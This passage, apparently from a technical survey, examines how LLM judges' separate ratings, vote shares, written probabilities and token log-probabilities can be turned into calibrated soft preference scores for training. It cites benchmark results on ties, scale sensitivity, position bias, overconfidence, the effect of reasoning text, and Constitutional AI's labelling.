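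In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored answers to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models, on a scale from 0 to 100, but used only about 20 distinct values. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Most of the apparent agreement came from prompts where all the answers were good or all were bad. A soft preference score depends only on the difference between two answers to one prompt, so the lower correlation is the relevant one.

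The most visible problem with separate scores was ties. On 7,000 pairs, separate scores tied 59.8% of the time, against 3.9% when GPT-5 compared the same answers directly. GPT-5 could detect differences between many of the tied answers. Among 3,662 pairs where the separate scores tied but the reference scores did not, direct comparison produced a winner 97.9% of the time and was right 78.5% of the time. The 7,000 pairs include 500 in which one answer was deliberately unhelpful, which makes direct comparison look slightly better.

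A tie becomes a soft score of 0.5 for any $k$. Training on these separate scores would therefore leave the reference model's odds unchanged for more than half of the pairs, including many where one answer was clearly better.

A finer scale can reduce ties, but not for every judge. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, moving from 9 to 99 possible scores lowered Llama-3.1-8B's tie rate from 35% to 24%, while GPT-4o's rose from 17% to 20%. In Landesberg's test, GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 available values.

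A compromise is to show the judge both answers and ask for two scores in one reply. The judge can then compare the answers, but position bias returns, so swap averaging is needed again. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known winners, GPT-4o without reasoning text was 84.0% accurate with separate scores, 87.4% with joint scores and 89.7% when it only named the better answer (a tie counts as half right). Llama-3.1-8B did best with joint scores, at 75.2%, and fell to 58.9% when it had to name the better answer. Both models date from 2024, and the small one may not be representative of current judges, but the results suggest that writing two scores can replace some of the reasoning that a weaker judge needs.

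### Favoured numbers

A judge that can write any whole number from 0 to 100 will in practice mostly use a handful of them. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions and state their confidence on that scale. The three most frequent values covered between 78% and 92% of each model's replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 in 68% of cases, and GPT-5.2 wrote 95 in 42%. Both ratings were too high, since Gemini was right in 79% of the cases where it wrote 100 and GPT-5.2 in 85% of the cases where it wrote 95. The spread may differ when a model judges a pair of answers instead of answering questions, but Landesberg's 20 distinct values suggest that a judge also uses few of the available numbers.

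When Dai and Wang changed the range to 0–73, GPT-5.2 still chose a multiple of five 77% of the time. With a range of 3–38, as many as 21% of one small model's replies were clearly outside it. Raising the lower end from 0 to 60 did not spread the replies over the new range, because the models still gave numbers near 100.

This matters for training because small differences near the top of the scale produce large differences in the target reward gap. A soft score of 0.95 corresponds to a gap of 2.9, and a score of 0.99 to a gap of 4.6. If a judge usually gives 100 for "clearly better", the developer has to cap the scores, as with unanimous votes.

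Some of a judge's preference for particular numbers exists before it reads the text it is rating. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) asked five models for random numbers within a scoring range. Llama and Prometheus favoured the highest scores, Gemma favoured both ends of the range, and Qwen and Mistral tended to write 1. Adding a description of the scoring task to the prompt changed these preferences considerably, so a developer correcting for them has to measure them on the specific task.

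Judges also differ in which part of the scale they leave unused. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), a study of clinical scoring, cites earlier findings that judges crowd their ratings towards the middle and avoid the extremes. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5-mini gave the maximum of 5 in 79% of its ratings on a scale from 0 to 5. Crowding in the middle shrinks the differences between answers' ratings, which a larger fitted $k$ can partly correct, but crowding at the maximum produces ties that no value of $k$ can break.

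Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20. They measured how well each model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, relative to its ability on the task, with 1 as the ideal. Every model did better with 0–20 than with 0–100, by between 0.03 and 0.08. The improvement is modest and would need to be tested on preferences, but the 0–20 scale is easy to try, and its steps of 0.05 are finer than the steps of 0.1 that ten votes provide.

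### Changing the scale changes the score

*Same Judgment, Different Scores* held the answers, the criteria and the judge fixed and varied only the range of permitted numbers. GPT-5-mini rated the answers on thirteen scales, and the study rescaled all the ratings to 0–100. After rescaling, 14.2% of ratings differed from those on the 0–5 scale by more than 10 points, and 5.7% by more than 20. Ratings were more sensitive to the choice of scale on tasks that call for an overall judgment of quality than on tasks with a checkable answer.

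The most striking results come from ranges that few developers would choose. When asked to score from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini wrote 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, apparently as a top score, but the conversion turned it into 80 out of 100. Switching between ordinary scales also changed ratings. Going from 0–5 to 0–1 moved 28% of them by more than 10 points on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, but only 5% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

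A shift in ratings distorts a preference score only if it affects one answer more than the other, and the judge's preference for certain numbers causes such uneven shifts. Some of the movement in ratings must also be ordinary variation between calls. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), from the same research group, found that GPT-5-mini gave the same score twice for only 80% of summaries, even with identical instructions and a temperature of zero.

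Stronger judges' ratings tend to change less when the scale changes, though not uniformly. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* compared the 0–5 scale with one from 0.74 to 1.48 and found that the share of ratings that moved by more than 10 points was 5% for Qwen3.7-Plus, 13% for GPT-5.4, 39% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 99% for Llama-3.1-8B. The language of the instructions also had an effect. When GPT-5-mini judged English answers to Arena-Hard prompts, 29% of its ratings moved with English instructions and 54% with Korean ones.

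Telling the judge to give an excellent answer the exact maximum is an easy partial fix. On the range from 6.2 to 7.2, this instruction cut the share of moved ratings from 65% to 3% for mathematics problems, where "excellent" means correct, but only from 97% to 72% for Arena-Hard. The instruction may also encourage ties at the top, which would make it a poor fix for soft scores.

*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* also tested the wording by reversing the scale, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent" while the criteria stayed the same. It converted the reversed scores back and compared them with the originals. It also had each judge repeat the original task to measure how much its scores varied without the reversal. On a set of 1,600 summaries, Gemma-4-31B gave the same scores 98% of the time when it repeated the original task, but only 81% of the time when the scale was reversed.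 For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86% and 82%, so reversal made far less difference. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, reversal lowered agreement by more than two percentage points in 30 of 35 cases.

Averaging the two directions works much like swap averaging. It raised accuracy in 17 of 21 combinations of judge and benchmark, and the gain was clearly above zero in nine of them. Some of the gain may come from breaking ties, since the average of two whole numbers can end in .5. Breaking ties would itself be useful for soft scores.

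### Overconfidence and probabilities that do not add up

The confidence that models state in writing is usually too high, and this is still a problem in strong models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of about 98 in its answers but was right about 82% of the time. The confidence stated by Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to its accuracy in the easier condition and slightly too high when the evidence was hard to find. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence in more than 90% of replies, whether or not the answer was right.

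Asking for a number may itself be partly why models overstate their certainty. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been unsure. The model wrongly claimed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it had to choose a number. This result comes from one model, but it is evidence against treating the written number as a direct reading of the uncertainty a model has computed internally.

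These results come from question answering, where a model rates its own answer, whereas a judge normally rates answers that other models wrote. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tested whether this difference matters by collecting a model's confidence in each of four mutually exclusive options, which should add up to 100%. When the prompt presented the answers as the model's own, the average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the measurement method. When the prompt presented them as the user's, the total was between 135% and 243%. A judge's ratings of other models' answers should therefore be less inflated, but probably still somewhat inflated.

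The evidence from judging itself is mixed. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had four models choose the more relevant of two search passages and found that their average confidence was almost the same for right and wrong verdicts. A newer judge, gpt-6-luna, did much better in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026). When it gave an option a probability of 0.8 or more, the paper's two authors, acting as raters, chose the same option 81% of the time. This result is encouraging but far from settled, because it comes from only two raters and 204 comparisons.

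Position bias also produces probabilities that do not add up. Li and colleagues tested both answer orders and had the judge write a probability for whichever answer came second, so the two probabilities should have added up to 1. For written probabilities without reasoning text, the sum was off by 0.22 on average for Gemma-2-9B and by 0.35 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Reasoning first reduced these errors only to 0.17 and 0.31. Suppose a judge writes 0.80 for answer 2 when it comes second and 0.55 for answer 1 when it comes second. Swap averaging gives answer 2 a score of $(0.80+0.45)/2=0.625$, while dividing by the total gives $0.80/1.35=0.593$. Both methods produce a consistent pair of probabilities, but swap averaging assumes that the bias adds a constant amount to whichever answer comes second, while dividing by the total assumes that it inflates both numbers by a common factor.

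### The case for written probabilities

The practice of asking a model to write a probability began outside judging. Li and colleagues cite Lin, Hilton and Evans's *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) for fine-tuning a model to state its confidence, with its own measured accuracy as the target. They credit the simpler method, a plain prompt for a confidence score, to Tian, Mitchell and colleagues' *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023). According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, the 2023 paper found that models trained on human feedback could state confidences that were better calibrated than their token probabilities, though still too high under simple prompts.

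There are strong practical reasons to ask the judge for a written probability. It takes one call per order, whereas a vote share needs ten or more, and it works through any interface that returns text, including those that hide log-probabilities. It also leaves room for reasoning text, which is one reason Li and colleagues give for preferring it to a separate numerical output attached to the model. The prompt can also name the population whose preference the developer wants, which a bare verdict does not express. Written probabilities are sometimes better calibrated than token log-probabilities, with average calibration errors of 0.12 and 0.27 respectively in Landesberg's data.

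Asking for a rating in a single call has two practical problems. Some replies contain no readable number, and *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found this common enough to require a minimum rate of readable replies before computing calibration. If these failures occur mostly on difficult pairs, dropping the replies will make the remaining scores look more decisive than they should.

The other problem is that each rating depends on the reasoning the judge wrote before it. A judge may write 0.90 after noticing an arithmetic error in answer 2, and 0.40 in another call where it overlooked the error. Neither number reflects how often the judge notices the error. If it notices half the time, the average over many calls is 0.65. Estimating that average takes repeated calls, though usually fewer than counting votes would, because each rating shows how strongly the judge prefers an answer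 as well as which one it prefers.

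## Reading token log-probabilities

A vote or a written rating is one sample from probabilities that the judge has computed. Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and some interfaces return the logarithms of the largest ones. If the next token has to be the verdict, a developer can read the judge's preference from those numbers without sampling.

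The prompt contains the user's request and both answers, and it stops exactly where the verdict should come. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* ended its prompts with "The more preferable output is:" and read the log-probabilities of the labels "(1)" and "(2)". Suppose a judge gives the token "1" a log-probability of $\lambda_1=-0.22$ and the token "2" a log-probability of $\lambda_2=-1.61$. Exponentiating turns these into probabilities of about 0.80 and 0.20. Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives the token-probability score:

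$$s=\frac{e^{\lambda_1}}{e^{\lambda_1}+e^{\lambda_2}}=\sigma(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)=0.80.$$

The developer then swaps the answers and runs the judge again. Answer 1 now comes second and carries the label "2", so its score is the renormalised probability of "2". If that is 0.55, the swap-averaged score is 0.675, the mean of 0.80 and 0.55. If the script still read the probability of "1" after the swap, it would average 0.80 with 0.45 and record 0.625. The developer might not notice the mistake, because 0.625 is also a plausible score.

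The formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, but $\lambda_1$ measures how likely the judge is to write a label, which may not track the quality of the answer.

### One reading in place of many votes

When the judge writes no reasoning text and runs at temperature 1, the vote share estimates the token-probability score, because each call samples its verdict from the same probabilities that the developer could read directly. If the judge assigns $p_1$ to "1" and $p_2$ to "2", and the script discards all other replies, the expected share of votes for "1" is $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$, which is the token-probability score. For a score of 0.80, the vote share has a standard error of 0.13 with ten votes and 0.04 with a hundred. Reading the probabilities directly avoids this sampling error, though hosted models show small numerical variation. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which compares a judge's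 output probabilities with its internal signals, calls a sampled verdict a "one-bit degradation" of the distribution behind it.

Repeated sampling and token log-probabilities agree only if the calls sample from the whole distribution at temperature 1. Many developers use top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities reach a set total and drops the rest. If that total is 0.95, a judge that gives "1" a probability of 0.96 will output "1" every time, so the vote share is 1.0 while the token-probability score is 0.96.

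Reading token log-probabilities removes the sampling error of the vote share but not the judge's bias. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) cites several earlier studies that found judges read this way to be badly overconfident. The scores can also add little to a binary label. With PaLM 2-L as the judge, *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* found that scores for the preferred answer in popular preference datasets clustered between 0.95 and 1.0. It had to construct pairs of more closely matched answers to get a wider spread.

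### Probability on other tokens

The two labels rarely account for all the probability. A judge might give "1" a probability of 0.56 and "2" a probability of 0.14, with the remaining 0.30 on words such as "Both" or "I". Renormalising divides 0.56 by the labels' total of 0.70, which gives 0.80. This is the probability that the judge chooses answer 1, given that it names one of the two, and it is a sensible score when the share on other words is small. If the labels total only 0.02, the same formula can still return 0.80, even though the judge would almost always write something else. For this reason, it helps to store the total with the score and reject pairs where the total falls below a set minimum.

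Some of the missing probability may belong to other spellings of the same verdict. In many models, "1" with a space before it is a different token from "1" without one, and "One" is a third. *Auditing the Judge* adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that express each verdict before renormalising. Suppose "1" has probability 0.50 without a space and 0.20 with one, while "2" has 0.25 and 0.02. The renormalised probability of "1" is 0.67 if only the tokens without a space are counted, and 0.72 if both spellings are.

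Labels that span several tokens need more care. If a model splits "(1)" into three tokens, the first is an opening bracket that "(2)" shares, so the bracket's probability can't be used to tell the two verdicts apart. The developer can end the prompt with the bracket and read the log-probabilities for the next token, or add the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each label.

Commercial interfaces that return log-probabilities often do so for only the top 20 tokens. If "2" is missing from the list and the twentieth token has a probability of 0.001, then "2" has a probability of at most 0.001. This bound is enough for a two-way verdict, where a missing label means a score close to 0 or 1, but it is a problem for long rating scales.

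The position of the verdict also matters. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) asked a judge to answer with one of four verdict letters and looked at the alternatives to the letter it wrote. The most likely alternatives were punctuation marks and fragments of continuing text, while the other three letters had log-probabilities between −24 and −30. Renormalising over the four letters would therefore have given near-certainty for the chosen letter every time. In some replies, the letter wasn't the first token. Checking the top alternatives for a few dozen pairs will usually reveal this kind of failure.

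### Combining the two orders

A developer can average the two orders as probabilities, as above, or average their log-odds, $\log\frac{s}{1-s}$, and convert the result back with $\sigma$.

| Score in each order | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.55 | 0.675 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 and 0.30 | 0.645 | 0.87 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Averaging the probabilities from the two orders gives the rate at which the judge would pick an answer if each call showed a random order, so it matches the vote share from calls that use both orders equally. Averaging the log-odds assumes that coming first adds a fixed amount to an answer's log-odds, so the effect cancels across the two orders. Averaging probabilities pulls the score towards 0.5 if that assumption holds, but averaging log-odds lets one overconfident reading dominate if it doesn't, as in the second row.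 *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* averaged probabilities, which is the safer default when nobody has measured the judge's position bias.

The result can also depend on whether the developer combines the two orders before or after choosing a winner. Suppose answer 1 scores 0.80 in one order and 0.45 in the other. Choosing a winner in each order gives one verdict for each answer, which is a tie, while averaging first gives 0.625 and a lean towards answer 1. Wang, Zhang and Choi's *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* tested this with Llama-3.1-8B, which could choose either answer or a tie after some reasoning. Taking the most likely verdict in each order and then combining the two gave 56.7% accuracy on RewardBench, while averaging the probabilities first gave 73.1%. GPT-4o, which contradicts itself less often, gained only 0.3 points. For Llama, then,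 the probabilities contained usable information about how strongly the judge leaned in each order, even when its verdicts contradicted each other.

### Expected ratings

The same reading works for numerical ratings. A judge about to write a rating $X$ from 1 to 9 has a probability for each of the nine numbers, and the developer can compute the expected rating,

$$\mathbb{E}[X]=\sum_{k=1}^{9}k\,P(X=k).$$

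Suppose the judge assigns answer 1 a probability of 0.45 for a rating of 8 and 0.55 for a 7, and assigns answer 2 a probability of 0.60 for a 7 and 0.40 for a 6. At temperature zero, the judge rates both answers 7, so they tie. The expected ratings, however, are 7.45 and 6.60. The conversion $\sigma(k\,(u_1-u_2))$ with $k=1$ turns this gap of 0.85 into a soft score of 0.70, though $k$ still needs to be fitted.

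The probability of superiority, which needs no $k$, follows from the same distributions:

$$P(X_1>X_2)+\tfrac12P(X_1=X_2).$$

In the example, answer 1 wins whenever it draws an 8 (0.45) and also when it draws a 7 against a 6 ($0.55\times0.40=0.22$). Both draw a 7 with probability 0.33. Counting a tie as half a win, the score is $0.67+0.165=0.835$. Computing it takes two token readings, whereas estimating it by sampling would take many calls.

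*TrustJudge* (2025) argues for using the expected rating because the most likely rating maps many different distributions to the same number. The expected rating also does this, though less often. For example, a distribution with all its probability on 5 and one split evenly between 1 and 9 both have a mean of 5. Wang and colleagues therefore divide the difference in expected ratings by a quantity that includes the standard deviation of that difference, so the difference counts for less when the judge's ratings are widely spread.

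The calculation above multiplies probabilities, which is valid when the judge rates each answer in a separate call. If the judge writes both ratings in one reply, the second depends on the first. The developer would then have to insert each possible first rating and read the second rating's probabilities after it, which takes nine readings on a scale from 1 to 9. Wang and colleagues used only the most likely first rating, because the full calculation was impractical through a commercial interface.

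The limit of 20 tokens matters again on long scales. On a scale from 1 to 99 without reasoning text, the rating tokens that GPT-4o's interface returned held only 0.88 of the probability on RewardBench and 0.90 on MT-Bench. The probabilities also reflect the judge's preference for certain numbers. With reasoning text on MT-Bench, GPT-4o gave a typical multiple of five a probability of 0.036, compared with only 0.002 for a neighbouring number.

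### The mean against the most likely token

According to Wang and colleagues, earlier works that used the expected rating, including Liu, Iter and colleagues' *G-Eval* (2023), noted its benefits but did not compare it with the most likely rating. Wang and colleagues made that comparison with four judges: GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, a small model specialised in evaluation. Each judge rated the answers separately, rated them together or named the better one, with and without a short explanation first. The tests were the four categories of RewardBench (2,985 pairs in all) and the 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which the human raters agreed unanimously. The mean of the distribution was more accurate than the most likely token in 92 of the 120 resulting combinations.

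When the judges wrote ratings, the gains were largest for separate ratings without reasoning text. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a tie counting as half right.

| Judge | RewardBench, most likely rating | RewardBench, mean | MT-Bench, most likely rating | MT-Bench, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 88.0 | 80.5 | 83.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2 | 79.3 | 71.9 | 81.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7 | 72.1 | 66.2 | 74.0 |
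| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0 | 75.2 | 73.5 | 81.6 |

Ties account for nearly all of this gain. GPT-4o's most likely ratings tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs, and on those pairs the mean picked the right answer 72% of the time. Since a tie earns half credit, the mean gained 22 points on those pairs, or 3.7 points overall, close to the observed gain of 4.0. For Llama-3.1-8B, 35% of pairs tied and the mean was right on 69% of them. Where the most likely ratings did not tie, the two methods were almost equally accurate. Ties were more common on MT-Bench, at 21% for GPT-4o and 45% for Llama.

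The figure of 92 out of 120 slightly overstates the mean's advantage. When a judge only named the better answer, Wang and colleagues picked a winner in each answer order for the "most likely" method, but for the mean they averaged the probabilities across both orders first. Some of the largest gains come from these cases. For example, when Mistral-7B reasoned before judging, its accuracy on MT-Bench was 51.5% with the "most likely" method and 73.5% with the mean. Their later analysis found that accuracy in this format depends mostly on whether the orders are combined before or after picking a winner, so these cases, a third of the total, are weak evidence about the mean itself.

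Many of the exceptions come from RewardBench's hard chat category, where small judges often did worse than guessing. When Mistral-7B named the better answer after reasoning, its accuracy in this category fell from 51.0% to 39.3%, probably because contradictory verdicts had earned half credit as ties and the averaged probabilities broke those ties in the wrong direction. Reading a distribution captures the judge's preference more fully, which helps only if that preference is right more often than chance.

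Wang and colleagues also tried scores that penalise risk. The simplest takes the first percentile of the judge's rating distribution, so an answer scores low if the judge gives even a 1% chance to a low rating. Another takes the expected rating and subtracts the typical size of a shortfall below it. An answer certain to get a 7 stays at 7, while one with an even chance of a 9 or a 5 has a typical shortfall of 1.41 and drops to 5.59. On RewardBench, the second method raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 88.0% to 88.4% and Llama's from 79.3% to 79.9%. On MT-Bench, it gained 0.2 points for GPT-4o and lost 0.1 for Llama. Gains this small hardly justify the extra step, and the adjusted score no longer estimates the average rating the judge would write.

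A judge can also rank a whole list of answers in one reply. At each rank, it assigns a probability to every answer not yet placed. The developer can compare two answers by renormalising their probabilities at each rank and averaging the results until one of them is placed. GPT-4o ranked the six MT-Bench answers to each prompt this way, giving soft scores for all 15 pairs from one reply. The mean squared error against the average human vote was 0.133, compared with 0.168 when using only the written order, but accuracy was slightly lower, at 85.9% against 86.8%. This format also had the strongest position bias of the three list methods in the study.

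### What reasoning text does to the distribution

Letting the judge explain itself before its verdict often doesn't improve the probabilities. Wang and colleagues rescaled the verdict options to run from 0 to 1 and measured the standard deviation of the judge's distribution. Reasoning narrowed the distribution in every setting they measured. When GPT-4o was asked to name the better answer on RewardBench, the average standard deviation fell from 0.065 without reasoning to 0.002 with it. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.318 to 0.215.

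With a distribution that narrow, the mean adds almost no information beyond the most likely token. Across the two rating formats, the mean was more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. When Llama rated responses separately, dropping the reasoning raised its RewardBench accuracy from 69.6% to 72.2% with the most likely rating, and from 72.7% to 79.3% with the mean.

Smaller judges that have to name the better answer are the exception. The table gives accuracy in per cent, using the averaged probabilities.

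| Judge | RewardBench, with reasoning | RewardBench, without | MT-Bench, with reasoning | MT-Bench, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.6 | 90.5 | 87.3 | 85.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2 | 68.6 | 80.0 | 76.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.9 | 59.1 | 73.5 | 65.5 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 69.7 | 48.8 | 75.4 | 33.4 |

Without reasoning in text first, a judge making a direct comparison must weigh two answers before it writes a single token, and the smaller models appear unable to do this reliably. They gain more from the reasoning than they lose from the narrower distribution. Without reasoning, Prometheus-2-7B did far worse than guessing on MT-Bench when it compared answers directly, but reached 81.6% when it rated each answer separately. A developer with a small judge can therefore often avoid the problem by asking for separate ratings.

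### Why one reading looks certain

Write $z$ for a reasoning text and $v$ for the verdict. A judge that reasons first picks answer 1 with probability

$$P(v=1\mid x)=\sum_z P(z\mid x)\,P(v=1\mid x,z).$$

*Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) gives this formula for models that reason before answering, and distinguishes the result from the probability obtained by asking the same model for an immediate answer. The formula sums over every text the judge might write, whereas reading the token probabilities gives only $P(v=1\mid x,z)$ for the one text it did write.

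Suppose a judge is equally likely to write any of three texts before its verdict, and they lead to probabilities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.04 of preferring answer 1. The first two texts identify an arithmetic error in answer 2. The third misses the error and criticizes the tone of answer 1. Each probability is close to 0 or 1, but their average is 0.66. The uncertainty is in which text the judge will write, and a verdict probability computed after one text doesn't reflect it.

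In *Cherry-pick Override*, the judge had to fill in a reasoning field before a verdict field, so the verdict token only recorded a choice already made in the reasoning. The paper warns that a near-zero probability for a verdict is not evidence that the judge never considered it. Feng and colleagues' result with Gemma4-31B is consistent with this. Two identical calls disagreed more often when the judge could reason, because the variation had moved from the verdict token to the reasoning text.

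Wang and colleagues generated one reasoning text per prompt, always choosing the most likely next token. They found that reading the token log-probabilities after this single text is often worse than reading them without reasoning. They did not test the average over many reasoning texts, which is the quantity in the formula.

Position bias changes in a similar way. When GPT-4o named the better answer on RewardBench, swapping the order of the answers changed its score by an average of 0.086 in absolute value with reasoning and 0.087 without. The average squared change was 0.083 with reasoning and 0.037 without. Since each absolute change lies between 0 and 1, the two averages can be nearly equal only if almost every change is close to 0 or 1. So with reasoning, GPT-4o kept its verdict for most pairs and completely reversed it for a few, whereas without reasoning, the order caused smaller shifts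 in many more pairs.

### Averaging over several texts

To estimate the average in the formula, a developer samples $N$ reasoning texts at temperature 1 and can then either count the verdicts or average the token probabilities. Both are right on average, and averaging is less noisy. Let $p_z$ be the verdict probability after text $z$ and $p$ its average over texts. The variance of a single vote splits into two parts:

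$$p(1-p)=\operatorname{Var}(p_z)+\mathbb{E}\big[p_z(1-p_z)\big].$$

The first part comes from the choice of text and the second from drawing the verdict token at the end. Averaging the token probabilities removes the second part and leaves a variance of $\operatorname{Var}(p_z)/N$.

How much this helps depends on how firmly each text commits the judge.

| Verdict probabilities after three equally likely texts | Average | Standard error, ten votes | Standard error, ten token readings |
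|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.95, 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.150 | 0.138 |
| 0.80, 0.70, 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.149 | 0.039 |

In the second row, a developer would need about fourteen times as many calls to match the token readings with votes. In the first row, the readings are barely better than votes because each one is close to the 0 or 1 that a vote would give. Reasoning tends to produce pairs like the one in the first row, so a judge that reasons usually has to generate many texts, whether the developer counts votes or reads token probabilities.

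### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) made early and influential use of token probabilities as training labels. The researchers, at Anthropic, trained a model to be harmless without any human labels for harm. A second language model acted as judge. Its prompt contained a conversation, one of 16 written principles chosen at random, and two candidate replies labelled (A) and (B), and ended with "The answer is:". The researchers normalised the log-probabilities of the two labels and used the results as targets for a preference model, which then supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. They labelled 182,831 pairs this way and combined them with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.

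Bai and colleagues report that when the judge wrote no reasoning text, these soft labels led to much better results than labels of 0 and 1. They suspect this is because the soft labels are fairly well calibrated. The claim deserves some caution, because they list it among strategies that seemed to help qualitatively and give no figures for the comparison. It also concerns a preference model and reinforcement learning, so it may not apply to DPO.

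Reasoning text made the larger judges considerably more accurate on 438 test comparisons of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Averaging the label probabilities over five reasoning texts improved accuracy slightly more. For training, however, the group computed each label from a single text, which usually stated which option was better, so the probabilities were generally close to 0 or 1. Models trained on these labels learned to give more extreme responses. The group then clamped the probabilities, replacing any value outside a chosen range with the nearest end of that range. A range of 0.20 to 0.80 helped slightly and 0.40 to 0.60 helped more, so the group used the narrower range for its main results.

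Clamping scores to between 0.40 and 0.60 does not recover the missing information. If almost every score is near 0 or 1, almost every clamped score is 0.40 or 0.60, which is still a binary label with a weaker target. Lowering the target from 0.98 to 0.60 reduces the reward gap it implies from 3.9 to 0.41.

Clamping can still bring the scores closer to the judge's average. For the pair with readings of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.04, a single reading has an expected squared error of 0.19 around the average of 0.66. Clamping to between 0.40 and 0.60 cuts this to 0.024, about the same as averaging eight texts. But clamping makes scores less accurate in clear cases. If every text gives 0.98, a single reading already matches the average, and clamping puts it off by 0.38. Whether clamping helps overall therefore depends on how many pairs are like the first, which a developer can check by sampling several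 texts for a small part of the data.

### Judges trained to reason

Some newer models are trained to reason before every answer, whatever the prompt requests. The simple computation fails for these models because the first token after the prompt is part of the reasoning. *SLMJury* (2026), a comparison of small judges that check solutions against a reference, gave its judges ten tokens for a one-word verdict. Models that always reason used all ten before giving a verdict. These models also need random sampling to work properly, so their reasoning varies between calls.

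Where a model allows it, a developer can turn the reasoning off and read the verdict token's probabilities directly, at some risk to accuracy. Otherwise the judge has to finish its reasoning first, and the probabilities apply only to that one reasoning text, as in the derivation. Wang and colleagues measured how narrow the distribution becomes in models from 2023 and 2024 that wrote a short explanation on request. Their results may not hold for models trained to reason, which may write thousands of tokens and change their verdict several times. Longer reasoning could lead different texts to the same verdict, in which case the probabilities from one run would be close to the average over many runs, or it could only make each text more decisive. A developer can check which happens by running the same pair ten times and comparing the probabilities.

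## How well calibrated the three scores are and how they can be corrected

Li and colleagues compared vote shares, written probabilities and token probabilities fairly, using the same judges, pairs and target for all three. The judges were Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and they scored 1,000 pairs of answers to general instructions. Each pair had ten votes, and the target was the share of those votes for one of the answers. The table gives the errors before any correction, and lower is better in every column.

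| Score | Gemma, mean squared error | Gemma, calibration error | Qwen, mean squared error | Qwen, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written probability, no reasoning | 0.126 | 0.118 | 0.182 | 0.185 |
| Written probability, with reasoning | 0.107 | 0.087 | 0.157 | 0.169 |
| Vote share, 10 calls | 0.125 | 0.140 | 0.192 | 0.217 |
| Vote share, 30 calls | 0.122 | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.208 |
| Token probabilities | 0.116 | 0.129 | 0.178 | 0.210 |

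Written probabilities with reasoning had the lowest error in all four columns, but token probabilities were better at picking winners. Token probabilities matched the majority of the ten votes on 80.7% of pairs for Gemma and 73.8% for Qwen, compared with 78.9% and 72.4% for written probabilities with reasoning.

Vote shares did badly mainly because of bias, which more calls cannot fix. The drop in squared error between ten and thirty calls gives a rough estimate of the error due to sampling, which is $p(1-p)/N$ for $N$ calls. For Gemma, the drop of 0.003 implies an average $p(1-p)$ of about 0.05. Unlimited calls would therefore reduce the squared error only to about 0.120 for Gemma and, by the same calculation, 0.180 for Qwen. Both are worse than the error of a single written probability. A judge that repeats its verdict in 95% of calls has a $p(1-p)$ of about 0.05, so most of Gemma's vote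 shares must have been close to 0 or 1. When asked to write a probability, the same judge can give an intermediate value such as 0.7 in one call.

Reasoning improved the written probabilities, although it narrows token distributions. Both can happen because a judge can weigh the two answers and write 0.65, but has to settle on one answer when it reasons toward a verdict. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* shows that settling on one answer can increase the error of token probabilities, measured against human votes on MT-Bench. When GPT-4o named the better answer, the mean squared error of its token probabilities was 0.136 with reasoning and 0.101 without, even though reasoning made it slightly more accurate. The lowest error, 0.087, came from a five-step scale (much better, better, equal, worse, much worse) without reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B was again the exception,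 with an error of 0.126 with reasoning and 0.135 without when it named the better answer.

All of these errors are large. Gemma's mean squared error of 0.107 corresponds to a typical error of 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sampling noise in the ten-vote targets adds at most 0.025 to the mean squared error, so Gemma's typical error against the true shares would still be at least 0.29.

### Whose votes the judges had to predict

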